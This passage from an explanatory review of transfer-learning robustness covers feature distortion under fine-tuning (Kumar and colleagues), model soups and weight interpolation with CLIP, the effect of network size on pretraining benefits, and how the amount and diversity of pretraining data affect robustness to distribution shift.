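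With frozen features, v rises to 1 and every prediction is correct. In fine-tuning, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then predicts every training example correctly, but b₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Training the output layer first avoids this, because v reaches 1 before the features change, and no error remains to change them.

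For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the frozen network's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned network's. This holds no matter how early fine-tuning stops, provided the shifted data include directions missing from the training data. Their proof that training the output layer before fine-tuning solves this problem applies only when the pretrained features are perfect.

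Their experiments support the main conditions. Fine-tuning won when the shifted data closely resembled the familiar data, as in the first row of the table. It also won on the animal task, by 71% to 66%, when they used a weaker pretrained network. When they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning's average rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for frozen features.

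The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% farther than those of shifted images, whereas the linear theory predicts no movement in unfamiliar directions. Training the output layer first did reduce both movements more than 15-fold.

Fine-tuning doesn't always involve this trade-off. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of adapting a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Accuracy on unfamiliar picture styles closely followed accuracy on familiar ones. This may differ from Kumar and colleagues' results because of the pretrained features, since Kumar and colleagues' theory favours freezing features only when they already suit the task. On one set of object photographs, however, robustness to attacks peaked at about 25% early in fine-tuning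 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%.

### Averaging the weights

In their 2021 experiments with CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues found another way to preserve robustness. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without fine-tuning, by matching each picture with captions that name the classes. They fine-tuned it, then interpolated linearly between the original and fine-tuned weights, as Neyshabur and colleagues had done with pairs of fine-tuned networks. An equal mix worked well across their tests. In a follow-up, *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model 72 times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on five shifted test sets.

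| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, not fine-tuned | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Large CLIP, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of those two | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Small CLIP, best of 72 fine-tuned models | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Average of selected models | 81.0 | 50.8 |

The model in the last row averages the weights of fine-tuned models, chosen by going through them from best to worst and keeping each one only if adding it didn't lower accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually end up in the same low-loss region of weight space. The average is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Combining the outputs of all 72 models gave almost the same scores, 81.2 and 50.8, but required running every model on every image.

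The first method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, while the second needs only several fine-tuned copies. The gains from averaging were much smaller for a stronger model pretrained on a larger version of JFT. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 90.78% to 90.94%, and its accuracy on shifted data rose from 84.68% to 85.02%.

### Network size and the source data

Muralidharan and colleagues also trained very small classifiers on one style of picture and tested them on others. ImageNet pretraining raised the accuracy of a classifier with 3.6 million weights from 29.5% to 39.4%. It made no difference to one with 219,000 weights, and it lowered the accuracy of one with 17,000 weights from 5.2% to 3.4%. The smallest network had reached only 21% accuracy on ImageNet itself, so it had learned little that could transfer.

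In Muralidharan and colleagues' detection tests, the benefit of pretraining depended on how the data changed as well as on network size. When the 17,000-weight network was trained to find people in street images and tested on surveillance images, it scored 7.1 out of 100 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.3 without. In the harder test, training on surveillance images and testing on street images, it scored 2.2 with pretraining and 2.0 without. Pretraining also gave no consistent benefit at any network size when the only change was a new set of overhead cameras in another room, probably because that change was too small to hurt performance much.

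The amount of pretraining data also matters. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that larger pretraining datasets and larger networks both improved robustness. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the pretraining data, fine-tuned the networks on 129,000 wildlife photographs, and tested them on pictures from new cameras. Pretraining on 25,000 images already gave a clear gain in effective robustness, while 5,000 gave roughly none.

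For a fixed number of pretraining images, dividing them among more or fewer classes made no difference to effective robustness. Pretraining on objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on animals, even though the target data contained only animals. However, natural-looking images worked much better than ten times as many fractals.

Diversity mattered more in other studies. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) cites one in which more varied source data improved self-supervised models only when the source closely resembled the target. It cites another in which a wider variety of objects helped CLIP generalise. These findings may be compatible with those of Ramanujan and colleagues, who mostly tested supervised pretraining on a single target and separated robustness from ordinary accuracy.
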